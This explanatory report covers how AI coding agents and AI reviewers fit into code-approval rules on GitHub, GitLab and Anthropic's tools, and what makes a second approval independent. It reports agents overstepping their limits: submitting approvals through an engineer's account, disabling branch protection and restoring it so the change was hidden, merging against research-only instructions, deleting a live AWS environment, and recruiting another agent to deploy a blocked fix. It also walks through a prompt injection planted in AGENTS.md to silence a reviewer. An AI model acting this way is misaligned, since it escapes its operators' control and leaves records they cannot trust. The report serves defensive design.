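OpenSSL, which maintains a widely used encryption library, adopted a tag four months before the kernel gave up its own. (OpenSSL is separate from OpenSSF, the security foundation behind Scorecard.) Under the policy OpenSSL (2026) announced in June, anyone who uses AI for a non-trivial part of a contribution must declare it in an Assisted-by line and sign an updated contributor agreement with clauses on AI. Unlike the kernel's tag, the agreement gives OpenSSL a signed commitment that it can hold contributors to, although they can still conceal AI use.

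OpenSSF belongs to the Linux Foundation, whose general advice to its projects is more relaxed. Its *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development* allows AI-generated contributions and recommends reviewing them like any other code. OpenInfra, the foundation behind the OpenStack cloud software, recommends adding an Assisted-by label but keeps the contributor's Signed-off-by line, so the label never replaces a person's name.

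### What a tag can and cannot prove

LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that without tags nobody will be able to easily tell whether AI-generated code introduced a serious defect. But the kernel's tag was already close to useless for this. If only half of the changes in the 7.3 cycle had help from AI, and every tag was accurate, about 44 per cent of the untagged changes would still have been AI-assisted.

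The objection has some force against the kernel's replacement. Participants at the summit suggested putting the information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, and leaving it out of the permanent record of each change. Reviewers would see it when they need it, but someone investigating a defect three years later may have to search old emails for it.

Tags can also credit an AI tool that wasn't used. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* describes a bug in Microsoft's VS Code editor that listed Copilot as co-author of commits even when the developer had switched AI features off. The post recommends copying Assisted-by lines into the signed record that accompanies a finished build. The signature would reveal later tampering, but if Ana left the line out of her commit, it would also be missing from the signed record.

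A record created by the agent's hosting service is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the developer's memory or honesty. Before the developer rewrote them, the Copilot commits in the Python thread named the agent as author and the developer as co-author, and linked to a session log. A company that wants this kind of record can run its agents on a server under the agents' own accounts and stop people from rewriting the commits. Using separate accounts creates the requester problem, which the company would not have if the agents worked under their developers' names.

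### Tool or untrusted contributor?

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, regards AI as a tool. When the developer Laurent Pinchart argued in October 2026 that the kernel still needed clear expectations about AI use, Torvalds replied sarcastically that developers should give up compilers as well. Linuxiac reports that his concern is whether people understand what they submit. Under the policy of webpack, a tool for packaging website code, the contributor likewise "is always the author" and is fully accountable.

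If the agent is a tool, the requester is the author. Ana wrote the change with unusually powerful software, so when she approves it, she is approving her own work.

But an agent can do things its user neither asked for nor knows about, which a compiler rarely does. It can pick a default Ana never considered, or follow an instruction an attacker planted in a file it read. GitHub's precautions for Copilot suit that risk better. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that, by default, GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project. When Copilot pushes code, the repository's automated workflows, such as its tests, don't run until a person allows them to, because they may have access to passwords and other secrets. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to remove that step, which gets test results sooner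 but lets code run before anyone has looked at it.

Treating the agent as an outsider is also flawed because it makes Ana look like an independent reviewer. She chose the task and can keep prompting until she gets the code she wants, so she and the agent are one party for the purpose of separate control.

The two views are compatible if a company applies them to different decisions. The company should treat the agent as Ana's tool when counting people and deciding who is answerable, and as an untrusted contributor when deciding what the agent may access and how closely someone should check its code. GitHub's rules for Copilot already come close to this, since they limit what the agent's code can do and don't count the requester's approval. Under the kernel's rules, a person answers for the whole patch and should expect more scrutiny the more of it a tool generated.

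An agent that runs on a schedule, such as one that updates the shop's libraries every night, has no requester in the ordinary sense. The shop could treat whoever maintains the agent's standing instructions as the requester. That person would answer for the agent's changes, and someone else would have to approve them.

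## Can an AI reviewer's approval satisfy the rule on code hosting platforms?

If Ana and her coding agent count as one party, someone else has to approve the agent's change. On GitHub, an AI reviewer can give that approval if an administrator allows it. But most of the feedback AI reviewers leave on a pull request doesn't count toward the approval required to merge.

### Comments, checks and approvals

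A GitHub reviewer can comment, request changes or approve, and only approvals count toward the number a repository requires. Status checks are a separate condition, so if a repository requires one approval and passing tests, more tests can't make up for a missing approval. If it requires only status checks, an AI reviewer that reports its result as a passing check can allow a merge that nobody has approved.

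| What the AI reviewer leaves | Does it count as a required approval? | Can it hold up a merge? |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the code | No | Only if the repository requires people to resolve all comments first |
| Copilot's assessment that a change is ready to approve | No | No |
| A status check | No | Yes, if it fails and an administrator has made it a required check |
| An approving review | Yes, if the platform counts approvals from that account | Only by its absence |

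Comments are a weak barrier even where a repository requires people to resolve them, because Ana can mark Copilot's comments as resolved without fixing anything. She can't dispute them with Copilot, which doesn't see replies to its comments, according to GitHub's guide to Copilot code review. GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026) explains that since September, Copilot has closed its own comments once a later commit addresses them.

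### How GitHub let Copilot approve changes

In July 2026, GitHub still told users in its guide that Copilot "always" left a comment and never an approval. In August, GitHub removed a limit that had kept Copilot from reviewing pull requests of more than 300 files or 20,000 lines.

On 1 September, GitHub added the assessment of readiness to every Copilot review and gave administrators the option of letting Copilot submit an approval that counts. The option is in public preview and off by default.

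Administrators control Copilot's approvals at three levels. Enterprise administrators can keep them off everywhere or leave the choice to the enterprise's organisations, which are groups of repositories under common management. Organisation administrators can turn approvals on or off for all their repositories, turn them on for some, or let each repository's administrators decide. Repository administrators can also choose which file paths Copilot may approve.

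The shop could use the path limits to let Copilot approve documentation but not login code. KIberblick's *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben* (2026), a German trade article, suggests letting Copilot approve changes to documentation, tests and translations, and leaving authentication, payments and the files that list outside libraries to human reviewers. Before relying on the limits, an administrator should test a pull request that changes files in both kinds of path.

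If Ana pushes new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval, and someone can request a new review. GitHub compares this to how it treats human approvals, but those lapse only if an administrator has turned on the setting that dismisses stale approvals. The shop should turn that setting on so that it doesn't matter whose approval came first.

When requesting a review, Ana can also choose between Lite, which targets glaring problems, and Balanced, which examines complex and security-sensitive code more deeply. Administrators can set a default for automatic reviews. GitHub's guide doesn't distinguish between approvals from the two levels, so an organization that relies on Copilot's approvals should make Balanced the default and check which level each review used. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), a Balanced review now uses three reviewer models and another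 model to combine their findings. This may reduce shared blind spots, depending on how different the models are.

If Copilot doesn't approve Ana's change, she can request another review. Ben would remember that he had already refused to approve it, but a language model can give a different verdict on the same code the second time, so a persistent author might get an approval without fixing anything.

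### The files Copilot doesn't read

Copilot's approval may not cover every file in a change. According to GitHub documentation quoted by KIberblick, Copilot's review excludes logs, SVG images and dependency files such as package.json, which lists the outside libraries a project uses. Dependency files matter most because an attacker can edit one to add a malicious library whose name resembles a familiar one. KIberblick found no statement on whether Copilot would approve a pull request containing only excluded files, and recommends trying it in a test repository.

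The same article calls dependency updates a good use for Copilot's approvals, but Copilot does not read the files these updates change. This undermines KIberblick's argument that, when a bot may open thirty update pull requests a week, a machine that reads them is better than a person who just clicks through.

Copilot's overview comment now lists the files Copilot didn't review and the reasons. The list helps if someone reads it before the merge, but not if GitHub merges the change automatically. It is safer to exclude file types that Copilot doesn't review from the paths it may approve. GitHub advises users to "supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review".

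### Can Copilot approve Copilot's work?

Since August, Copilot has reviewed pull requests by its own coding agent as fully as any others. Whether it may also approve them is less clear. Neither GitHub's September announcement nor its guide makes an exception for Copilot's own code. GitHub bans authors from approving their own pull requests, but the ban may not apply here because Copilot's reviewer has a separate account.

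GitHub doesn't count Ana's approval of a change she asked Copilot to write, so another reviewer has to approve it. If Copilot can approve its own work, it could be that reviewer. GitHub would then count the approval of the product that wrote the code but not that of the only person who might have read it.

The shop can test whether Copilot's approval counts for code Copilot wrote by asking it for a small change in a test repository, requesting its review and seeing whether GitHub allows the merge. If it does, the shop can add a required check that fails when Copilot wrote the code and gave the only approval. GitHub made such a check easier to write in November, when it started explicitly labelling Copilot's reviews in the data that other software can read.

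Copilot can also write part of a change that Ana started by hand. Its comments often include replacement code that she can accept in a couple of clicks, or she can choose "Fix with Copilot" to have the coding agent commit a fix to her pull request. The new commit cancels any earlier approval by Copilot, but Copilot may then review its own fix. The shop's check should therefore cover who wrote each commit, as well as who opened the pull request.

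Copilot's approval probably doesn't satisfy a rule that requires a code owner's approval. GitHub's guide compares it to a teammate's approval, and a teammate who doesn't own a file can't satisfy the code-owner rule for it. Palo Alto Networks' *Required reviews can be bypassed using GitHub Actions* also recommends code-owner approval as a defence against automated approvals, and that defence wouldn't work if any bot could give the required approval. A bot might still qualify if an organization named it as a code owner or added it to a team that owns files, so organizations should do neither.

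### A change can include its reviewer's instructions

Teams can write instructions for Copilot's reviews in files stored with their code, such as AGENTS.md, REVIEW.md or copilot-instructions.md. Copilot reads these files from the head branch, which contains the proposed edits, rather than from the base branch, which will receive them. GitHub says this lets people test new instructions before merging them.

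It also lets an author influence the review of their own change. Suppose an attacker takes over Ana's account and opens a pull request that stops login sessions from ever expiring. In the same pull request, the attacker adds a line to AGENTS.md stating that permanent sessions are intentional and need no comment. Copilot reads that line before it reviews the code. The line wouldn't look unusual, because GitHub suggests using this file to explain which patterns are intentional. Copilot might still flag the change, since a model can recognise an instruction as suspicious, but the shop can't rely on that.

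When Copilot could only comment, such an attacker could perhaps suppress a warning but still needed Ben's approval. If Copilot's approval counts, the attacker may not need anyone else's, so the arrangement fails the test of separate control.

The same thing can happen without an attacker. A coding agent that updates AGENTS.md during its task may record its own choice of default as the team's intention, and Copilot may accept that choice when it reviews the code. This would be hard to spot afterwards. GitHub can show which instructions Copilot reported using for a comment, but an instruction that stops Copilot from commenting leaves no comment to check.

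The simplest remedy is for repository administrators to stop Copilot from using custom instructions in reviews, though Copilot then has less information about the project's conventions. A team that wants to keep the instructions can assign human code owners to every file that contains them. GitHub takes its list of owners from the base branch, so a pull request can't reassign its own owners. Neither remedy protects against prompt injection elsewhere in the change, such as a code comment written to mislead the reviewer.

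### Anthropic's reviewer and its approver

Anthropic's Code Review, introduced in March 2026, initially did not approve pull requests. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) described approval as "still a human call". The product used a team of agents to look for bugs in parallel, check the findings for false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. It then posted a summary and comments on particular lines.

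Code Review's findings also don't block a merge by themselves. But according to Anthropic's course on AI-assisted development, Code Review publishes the number of findings at each severity in machine-readable form. The shop could use these counts to create a required check that fails on any serious finding. The AI reviewer could then block Ana's change, and a false alarm would delay it. She would still need approval from Ben, who could catch bugs the AI missed.

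In November, Anthropic added a separate approver, Claude Approvals. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) announced that Claude could review pull requests, fix them and approve those that a team's policy allows. KIberblick's *Claude Ship* (2026) describes Claude Approvals as one of three agents, along with Code Review and PR Steward, which pushes commits to repair failing checks and deal with review comments.

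Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a policy file in the repository that sets how many people must approve changes to each path and where Claude may approve. A rule can depend on how many lines changed, who opened the pull request, or a model's judgement of how risky the change is. If several rules match, the strictest applies. Claude Approvals reads this policy from the default branch, usually main, so a pull request can't loosen the policy that governs it.

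| | Copilot code review | Anthropic's Code Review | Claude Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can its approval count on GitHub? | Yes, since September 2026 | No, it doesn't approve | Yes, since November 2026 |
| Who can turn approvals on? | Administrators | Nobody | Anyone who can merge a policy file into the default branch, once the product is set up |
| What has to happen before it approves? | Copilot reviews the change | Not applicable | The policy allows it; no review is needed unless the policy requires one |

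As the last row shows, a rule that lets Claude approve doesn't start a Code Review, so Claude can approve a change that, as Anthropic puts it, "nothing has reviewed". GitHub can then count that approval as the one its rule requires. Such an approval shows only that the change fitted the policy, so it fails the test of independent judgement however capable the model is. A company should let Claude approve only when Code Review passes.

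The way Claude Approvals counts people can also mislead. The policy sets a number of "seats", and the author can fill one of them. If Ana writes a change, two seats can mean Ana and Ben, which is an ordinary two-person rule. One seat can mean Ana alone, whereas one required approval on GitHub means an approval from someone other than the author. With no seats, a bot's pull request can merge without any person looking at it.

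Reading the policy from the default branch doesn't protect the other files that guide Claude. *Claude Approvals* (Mawer, 2026) criticises the permissive starter policy for leaving those files unguarded. Under such a policy, an attacker could change them in one pull request, get Claude's approval, and benefit from the new instructions in the next. Mawer recommends letting a model's judgement of risk add reviewers but never remove them, so a model that wrongly rates a change as safe can't reduce the review below the level the company has set.

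### Settings that keep the second party human

Even with Copilot's approvals off, software can still be the second party, because GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated workflows, can also approve pull requests if an organisation allows it. Palo Alto Networks warns that anyone with write access could then create a workflow that approves and merges their own change. It prefers turning off the setting that counts these approvals. For companies that need them, it recommends requiring code-owner approval or, failing that, at least two approvals.

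Requiring two approvals guarantees a human reviewer only if software can supply at most one of them. If the shop also lets Copilot approve, the workflow could give one approval and Copilot the other. For any other AI reviewer the shop installs, an administrator needs to know whether it submits approving reviews and whether the platform counts reviews from its account.

Anthropic's course recommends that companies needing separation of duties require approval from code owners, give every path an owner, and make sure the owners are people. It advises against relying on a plain count of approvals, because GitHub can include a bot's approval in that count. Any path without an owner would be subject only to the plain count, which a bot might satisfy. A company can avoid this by starting its owners file with a rule that covers the whole repository. It should also check that no team named in the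 file includes a service account.

The course also recommends dismissing approvals when new commits arrive, turning off bypass so that administrators must also follow the rule, and keeping code owners' credentials away from agents.

These settings don't solve the requester problem for agents other than Copilot, because Ana may be the human code owner of the files her agent changed. The shop still needs its own check on requesters.

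Claude Approvals can help enforce a rule that requires human approval. A policy with two seats and no approval by Claude counts only approvals from people. To enforce the policy, an administrator has to make the product's check required on GitHub and take the policy out of observe mode, in which the product normally reports what it would have decided without blocking anything.

Projects can also count human reviews themselves. The nixpkgs project, which maintains the software packages for the NixOS operating system, has a script that discards pull request reviews from GitHub apps, other bots and deleted accounts. The project later changed the script to discard reviews by the pull request's author as well. A company could run a similar script as a required check, so that approvals from Copilot, Claude or a workflow would not count. The nixpkgs script recognises bots by a username ending in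 "[bot]" or by the account type that GitHub records, so it would still count reviews from a service account registered as an ordinary user, or from an agent logged in as Ben.

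## What happens when agents hold accounts or credentials that can approve changes?

GitHub can check whether an approval came from a different account than the author's, but not who controls that account. A developer who set up the software that approves her change, or who can log in to its account, is both author and approver through two accounts.

Colleagues seldom share passwords, so approval from a second account used to be decent evidence that a second person was involved. Approval from an agent's account is much weaker evidence. The organization has to check who can change the agent's prompt, its code, and the passwords or access tokens that let it act through the account.

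| What Ana can change | What she can then do |
|---|---|
| The approving agent's prompt | Tell it that her change is safe |
| The code that runs the agent | Make it approve her pull requests without examining them |
| The account's keys | Submit the approval herself without running the agent at all |

An attacker who takes over Ana's account can do the same. The approving account is under separate control only if Ana cannot change any of the three.

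### An agent with its own account

This problem is older than coding agents. In January 2022, GitHub added a setting to keep approvals by automated workflows from counting, but left it off by default to avoid breaking workflows that relied on those approvals. That May, GitHub extended the setting so it could also stop workflows from opening pull requests.

Some teams deliberately use one bot to approve another bot's changes. The University of Cambridge's *Auto-merging renovatebot Merge Requests* describes how one of the university's software teams handles routine library updates on GitLab. A bot called renovatebot opens the merge requests, but the team's rules require approval from someone other than the author. The team says it gets around this rule with a second bot, triagebot, which approves any merge request that renovatebot has opened and set to merge automatically.

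GitLab counts two accounts, but one team configures both bots. Triagebot's decision depends on who opened the merge request, not on what the code does. As precautions, the team requires automated tests to pass, and triagebot's approval lapses if someone else pushes a change. These make it harder for an outsider to slip code into an update, but they don't add a second judgement of the code itself.

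Merging small library updates without review may be sensible, but an explicit exemption would then be a more accurate record than an approval from triagebot. GitLab's *Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies* announced such an exemption in version 18.2, which lets organisations name service accounts that may bypass their approval policies. Anyone who steals an exempt account's credentials can bypass the policies too, so the organisation has to guard them closely.

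Coding agents can be paired in the same way. Two automations built by one user count as two parties once they run under different identities, according to *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, a thread on Cursor's support forum.

A service account can still provide separate control if another team writes the reviewer's prompt, approves changes to its code and holds its keys. Ana can then influence the reviewer only through the change she submits, roughly as she would with Ben.

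### An agent with its operator's permissions

An agent that runs on Ben's computer can often act through his accounts. If Ben can approve pull requests, the agent can too, and GitHub records the agent's approval as Ben's. If the agent approves Ana's change, the record shows two people, Ana as author and Ben as approver, even if Ben never opened the change.

Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, measured how often agents submitted approvals through a person's account at Bashi AI, a London startup with a three-person engineering team. Manji, the technical lead, ran many sessions of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in parallel, mostly through Manji's GitHub account. One session reviewed the other engineers' pull requests and submitted the approvals. Manji compared GitHub's records with saved session transcripts. From 28 September to 16 October 2026, the lead's account approved 86 pull requests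 by colleagues, and an agent submitted every approval.

From 3 October, all 263 changes that reached the main branch, not counting a bot's library updates, had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted as Manji. Of those 71, 57 also showed signs that an agent had helped write them.

Manji made some of the decisions in those 71 cases and had an agent pass them on, but left others to the agents and kept no record of which was which. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit at the time, and 43 of the 71 changes had already gone live. Manji expects an auditor to read the approvals as the technical lead's, and plans to disclose how the agents submitted them.

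The agents could also use the lead's account to change the branch protection settings. On 25 September, an agent turned off the rule that made administrators follow the approval requirement. It and its helper agents merged nine pull requests before turning the rule back on about two hours later. Four days after that, a script run by an agent set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one pull request, and restored the setting ten seconds later. Anyone who checked the settings afterwards would have seen the rule in force.

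Written instructions didn't reliably limit what the agents did. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. The paper covers one small company, and Manji both ran the agents and wrote the paper, so the numbers may not be typical. But any company that lets agents work through its engineers' accounts will have the same gap in its records.

### The Kiro incident at AWS

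An agent with enough permissions can skip the pull request and change a live system directly, and a review rule on the main branch does not prevent this.

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers what they spend, had a 13-hour outage. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that AWS's own coding agent, Kiro, had caused it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval normally required.

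Amazon replied that user error, not AI, caused the outage. It said someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions that a person or program can use), and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The outage affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions, and Amazon said no customers had contacted it about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. The Financial Times reported another outage involving a different AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, but Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

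The two sides disagree about whether to blame AI, but their accounts of the access problem are compatible. The engineer had too much access, and Kiro could use it. Amazon is right that a person could have done the same damage by hand. But an agent with excessive permissions may try deleting a live environment the first time it gets stuck, while an engineer with the same permissions may go years without doing so because it rarely seems like a good solution.

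Amazon also pointed out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. This helps prevent surprises, but it doesn't add a second party, because the person who authorises the action is the one operating the agent.

After the incident, Amazon added "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers use. The phrase could mean that a colleague reviews each action, or only that a colleague approves the engineer's access beforehand. In the second case, an agent could still use that access to do something neither person had considered.

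### Did Amazon require senior engineers to sign off?

Amazon disputed reports of another review rule in March 2026, after several outages on its shopping site. The Financial Times had reported on an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. Junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes, according to the report as relayed in *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026). Amazon told Rogelberg that it had no such requirement.

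Amazon then published a post denying reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that AI-written code had caused none of the incidents and that only one involved an AI tool. In that case, Amazon said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

Internal documents suggest that Amazon tightened some reviews. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites CNBC's report that Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages, and only the earlier one named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor. NDTV cites a Business Insider report of a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, in which engineers had to document each change and get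 two reviews before deploying it.

These reports and Amazon's denial could both be accurate. A rule requiring two reviews for every change to a critical system applies whether or not AI wrote the change, even if AI-related incidents helped prompt the rule. The senior sign-off is harder to reconcile with the denial, unless Treadwell proposed it and Amazon never adopted it, so the sign-off can't be cited as established Amazon policy.

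A rule based on the system would also be easier to enforce. A rule that applies only to AI-assisted changes depends on engineers disclosing that they used AI, and the Linux kernel project gave up on making its contributors disclose it.

### Several agents under one person

Ana could run one agent that writes her changes and another that reviews them, each with its own account. Because she would write both prompts, the reviewing agent would not bring a second party into the review. Arrangements like this may be common. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47 per cent said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. The figure doesn't show how often such a review counts as an approval.

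*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell whether an added agent limits what the others can do. For a given outcome, such as deleting a file outside the project, the method is to look for the smallest groups of participants that can bring it about. The added agent separates authority if the outcome requires its participation. If the agent can bring about the outcome alone, it only replicates authority that another agent already had.

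They applied this to 599 possible outcomes in three coding agents. In OpenAI's Codex, in the mode where the user approves requests, 279 of the 597 achievable outcomes needed both the agent and the user. With full access, the agent could achieve every outcome alone. In OpenCode's planning mode, the main agent can't use the ordinary file-editing tool, but it can run commands that edit files or hand the job to another agent that can edit them. OpenCode could therefore achieve the same 537 outcomes in planning mode as in building mode.

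Chen and colleagues measure how many participants an action needs, counting anyone or anything whose contribution the system can attribute individually. Codex therefore scored the same whether the user or an AI reviewer approved its requests. This limits the measure's use for a two-person rule, because it does not assess whether one person controls all the participants.

Agents can also get around a restriction by asking one another for help, even when nobody has told them to. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes a case at the company. Anthropic's incident-response agent reads logs from live systems, finds the cause of an incident and writes up what happened. It had permission to read those logs, write documents and post in company channels, but not to deploy a fix.

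After Anthropic upgraded the model, the incident-response agent contacted another Claude agent over Slack on its own initiative. It asked that agent, which could write code, to push the fix. A human review stopped the attempt, as Anthropic had designed it to.

Each agent's permissions looked reasonable separately, but together the two agents could do what Anthropic had kept the incident-response agent from doing. If the other agent had been able to merge without human review, the fix could have gone live without any person asking for it. An AI approver might have stopped it too, but only if the incident-response agent couldn't persuade that approver as well.

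Clinton's lesson was to draw the boundary around "access and actions", not around a model's instructions or what people believe the model can do. An agent's access includes the other agents it can reach. The upgrade changed the agent's behaviour but not its permissions, which shows why beliefs about a model are a poor boundary. Anthropic did not cut its agents off from each other in response, and Clinton says they now routinely communicate over Slack, so the permissions of whichever agent receives a request matter more.

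### Giving each agent one job

Clinton recommends giving every agent a single-purpose identity with the fewest permissions its job requires. At the shop, the agent that writes code could push to its own branches but not to main, and the agent that reviews code could read and comment. Neither would use an engineer's login or be able to change the protection settings. If something went wrong, the shop could see which agent had acted and revoke its credentials without locking out a person.

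Giving agents separate identities doesn't stop one from approving another's work. As Manji points out, the GitHub permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. A team would still have to require approval from human code owners and keep the owners' credentials away from agents.

### GitLab links the agent to its requester

In January 2025, GitLab announced a system that addresses the requester problem by putting two identities into one access token. When Ana asks an agent for a change, the agent works through a service account, but its token also identifies Ana. GitLab's *Composite identity* explains that the agent can access a project only if both Ana and the service account can. If their roles differ, the more restrictive one applies.

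A GitLab agent doesn't gain administrator permissions just because an administrator started it. This is safer than giving an agent all of its operator's permissions, as AWS reportedly did with Kiro.

GitLab also names Ana as the author of the merge request, even though the service account creates the commits and opens the request. It reasons that "prompting an AI system to write code is equivalent to writing the code yourself". By default, authors can't approve their own merge requests on GitLab, so Ana can't approve this one. GitHub gets a similar result for Copilot by not counting the requester's approval. GitLab's method is neater because it relies on the ordinary rule about authors.

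GitLab's linked identities offer less complete protection if Ben asks an agent to add something to Ana's merge request. Ana is still the author, so the rule against authors approving their own merge requests doesn't stop Ben from approving his addition. GitLab's developer documentation says that when an agent pushes a commit directly, Git should record the person who asked for it as the committer. A project can bar committers from approving, but that setting is optional. A team that relies on linked identities should turn it on and test whether it stops Ben from approving.

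GitLab can't link a scheduled agent to a requester. It runs the agent under a dedicated service account, and only that account's role limits what the agent can do. The shop would therefore have to bar whoever maintains the agent's instructions from approving its changes. Linking agents to requesters also can't help if an agent on Ben's laptop uses his personal credentials, because GitLab then attributes the agent's actions to Ben.

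### Tempo asks for a fingerprint

Manji argues that a record of a person's decision should count only if it comes through a channel the agent can't use. Tempo, which develops a payments blockchain, has built such a channel. *Human Authorization in Agentic Workflows* (da Silva, 2026) describes the system, called Voight-Kampff.

Each reviewer first registers a Mac. The software creates a secret signing key in the Mac's Secure Enclave, a protected part of its hardware. Nobody can copy the key out, and it works only after a successful fingerprint scan. If someone adds another fingerprint to the Mac, the key stops working. Tempo's server keeps the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them.

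Suppose Ben is reviewing Ana's pull request:

1. Ben approves it on GitHub, and GitHub notifies Tempo's server.
2. The server checks that the notice really came from GitHub and that Ben's approval applies to the latest version of the code. It then sends a request to his laptop that expires after a short time.
3. The laptop shows Ben the repository, the pull request and the commit, and asks for his fingerprint.
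4. Ben touches the sensor. The laptop signs a short message containing the request's ID, his decision, the time and an identifier for his key.
5. The server checks the signature and confirms that the request belongs to Ben and is still open. It also rejects old messages, so an attacker can't reuse an earlier approval.
6. The server saves the result in a record that nobody can alter afterwards and marks a required status check on GitHub as passed.

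If the system works as designed, this proves that an authorised person was at the laptop and agreed to that request. An agent with Ben's GitHub credentials could complete step 1, as the agents at Bashi AI did with Manji's, but it couldn't touch the sensor. Ben would see a request to confirm an approval he hadn't given and could refuse it.

Touching the sensor doesn't prove that Ben read the code. It takes a moment whether the change is two lines or 2,000, and Ben could do it after reading only an agent's summary. If he gets requests all day, he might also confirm one that an agent started. At Bashi AI, the system would have shown that Manji agreed to each of the 71 changes, but not whether Manji had looked at them.

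The proof also depends on who controls Tempo's server. The message that Ben's laptop signs contains the request's ID but not the code or the commit, so the server's records are needed to show which version he approved. Someone who can change the server's code could mark the check as passed without Ben. An agent with administrator rights on GitHub might not need access to the server, since it could turn off the required check, merge the change and turn the check back on, much as the agents at Bashi AI did with required approvals.

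A fingerprint check also doesn't stop people from approving changes they asked an agent to make. If Ana approves her own agent's pull request, Tempo's system confirms only that she was there, so the shop would still have to reject approvals from the person who requested the change.

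## Does an AI reviewer catch what a second person would?

Secure accounts and fingerprint checks can show who approved Ana's change, but not whether the approver would have noticed a mistake in it. On known bugs in open-source projects, the best AI reviewers now find most of the bugs that human reviewers found and many that people missed. AI reviewers do worse in large private codebases, and they tend to miss the same things as one another. Many published figures measure how good an AI reviewer's comments are, but the value of its approval depends on what it misses.

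### Precision, recall and miss rate

Suppose an AI reviewer checks 100 changes, 20 of which contain a defect. It objects to 15, and 12 of those are defective.

| Measure | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | What share of the changes it objects to are defective? | 12 of 15, or 80% |
| Recall | What share of the defective changes does it object to? | 12 of 20, or 60% |
| Miss rate | What share of the defective changes would it pass? | 8 of 20, or 40% |

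For an approval, the miss rate matters most. If the shop merges whatever the AI reviewer approves, the eight defective changes it missed go live, however good its comments on the other twelve were.

Most studies count a bug as found if the AI reviewer mentions it anywhere in its comments. This doesn't directly measure whether the AI catches what a second person would. The AI can mention a bug, call it minor and approve the change anyway, or it can reject a defective change for the wrong reason.

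### Why good comments can come from a weak gate

Engineers stop reading comments from a reviewer that is often wrong, so vendors have a reason to make their reviewers comment only when their confidence is fairly high. Suppose the shop's reviewer now objects to only five of the 100 changes, all of them defective. Its precision has risen from 80 to 100 per cent, and Ana will be happier with it. But it now passes 15 of the 20 defective changes, so its miss rate has risen from 40 to 75 per cent.

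OpenAI made this trade deliberately. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted "modestly reduced recall" in their Codex reviewer so that developers would trust its comments. They wanted findings that maximise:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of a person checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

This rule is sensible for comments, but it also implies that no single setting suits all code. A 10 per cent chance of a defect isn't worth Ana's time if the defect would lose the shop ten minutes, but it is well worth raising if the defect would let strangers into customers' accounts. OpenAI lets teams adjust the balance with their own instructions. A team that relies on the reviewer's approval should ask for more findings than one that only wants useful comments.

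*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested AI reviewers on changes with known defects. In an extreme case, 78.0 per cent of the comments from Google's reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, were useful, but it detected only 8.1 per cent of the defects. A team that judged it by its comments would think it was a good reviewer. The best systems found about a third of the defects, and the paper advises against letting such agents gate merges.

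Asking for more comments has drawbacks too. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) examines 7,416 bot comments on agent-written pull requests. Pull requests with more bot comments tended to take longer to merge, and their comments were less relevant on average, but both correlations were weak.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have reported

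OpenAI automatically reviews every internal pull request with its Codex reviewer. The author changes the code after 52.7 per cent of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36 per cent of pull requests that Codex wrote alone, and 46 per cent of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53 per cent of comments on human-written pull requests. These figures suggest that many of the comments are worth acting on, but they don't measure how many defects the reviewer missed.

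OpenAI also tested recall by measuring how many known issues in its own codebase GPT-5.1-Codex could find again with different amounts of computing. An earlier reviewer had found these issues, and people had confirmed them. The model found a large share of the serious ones with a small fraction of the computing it takes to write the code. As Trębacz and colleagues point out, though, the test covers only issues people had already identified. It couldn't include a defect that both the earlier reviewer and the engineers had overlooked.

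Anthropic has published figures of three kinds for its own engineering, and they are easy to confuse.

| Anthropic's figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 54% of pull requests get substantive review comments, up from 16% before Code Review | How often review produces comments |
| Engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect | Roughly, precision |
| Current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents | Recall, on bugs that had already caused incidents |

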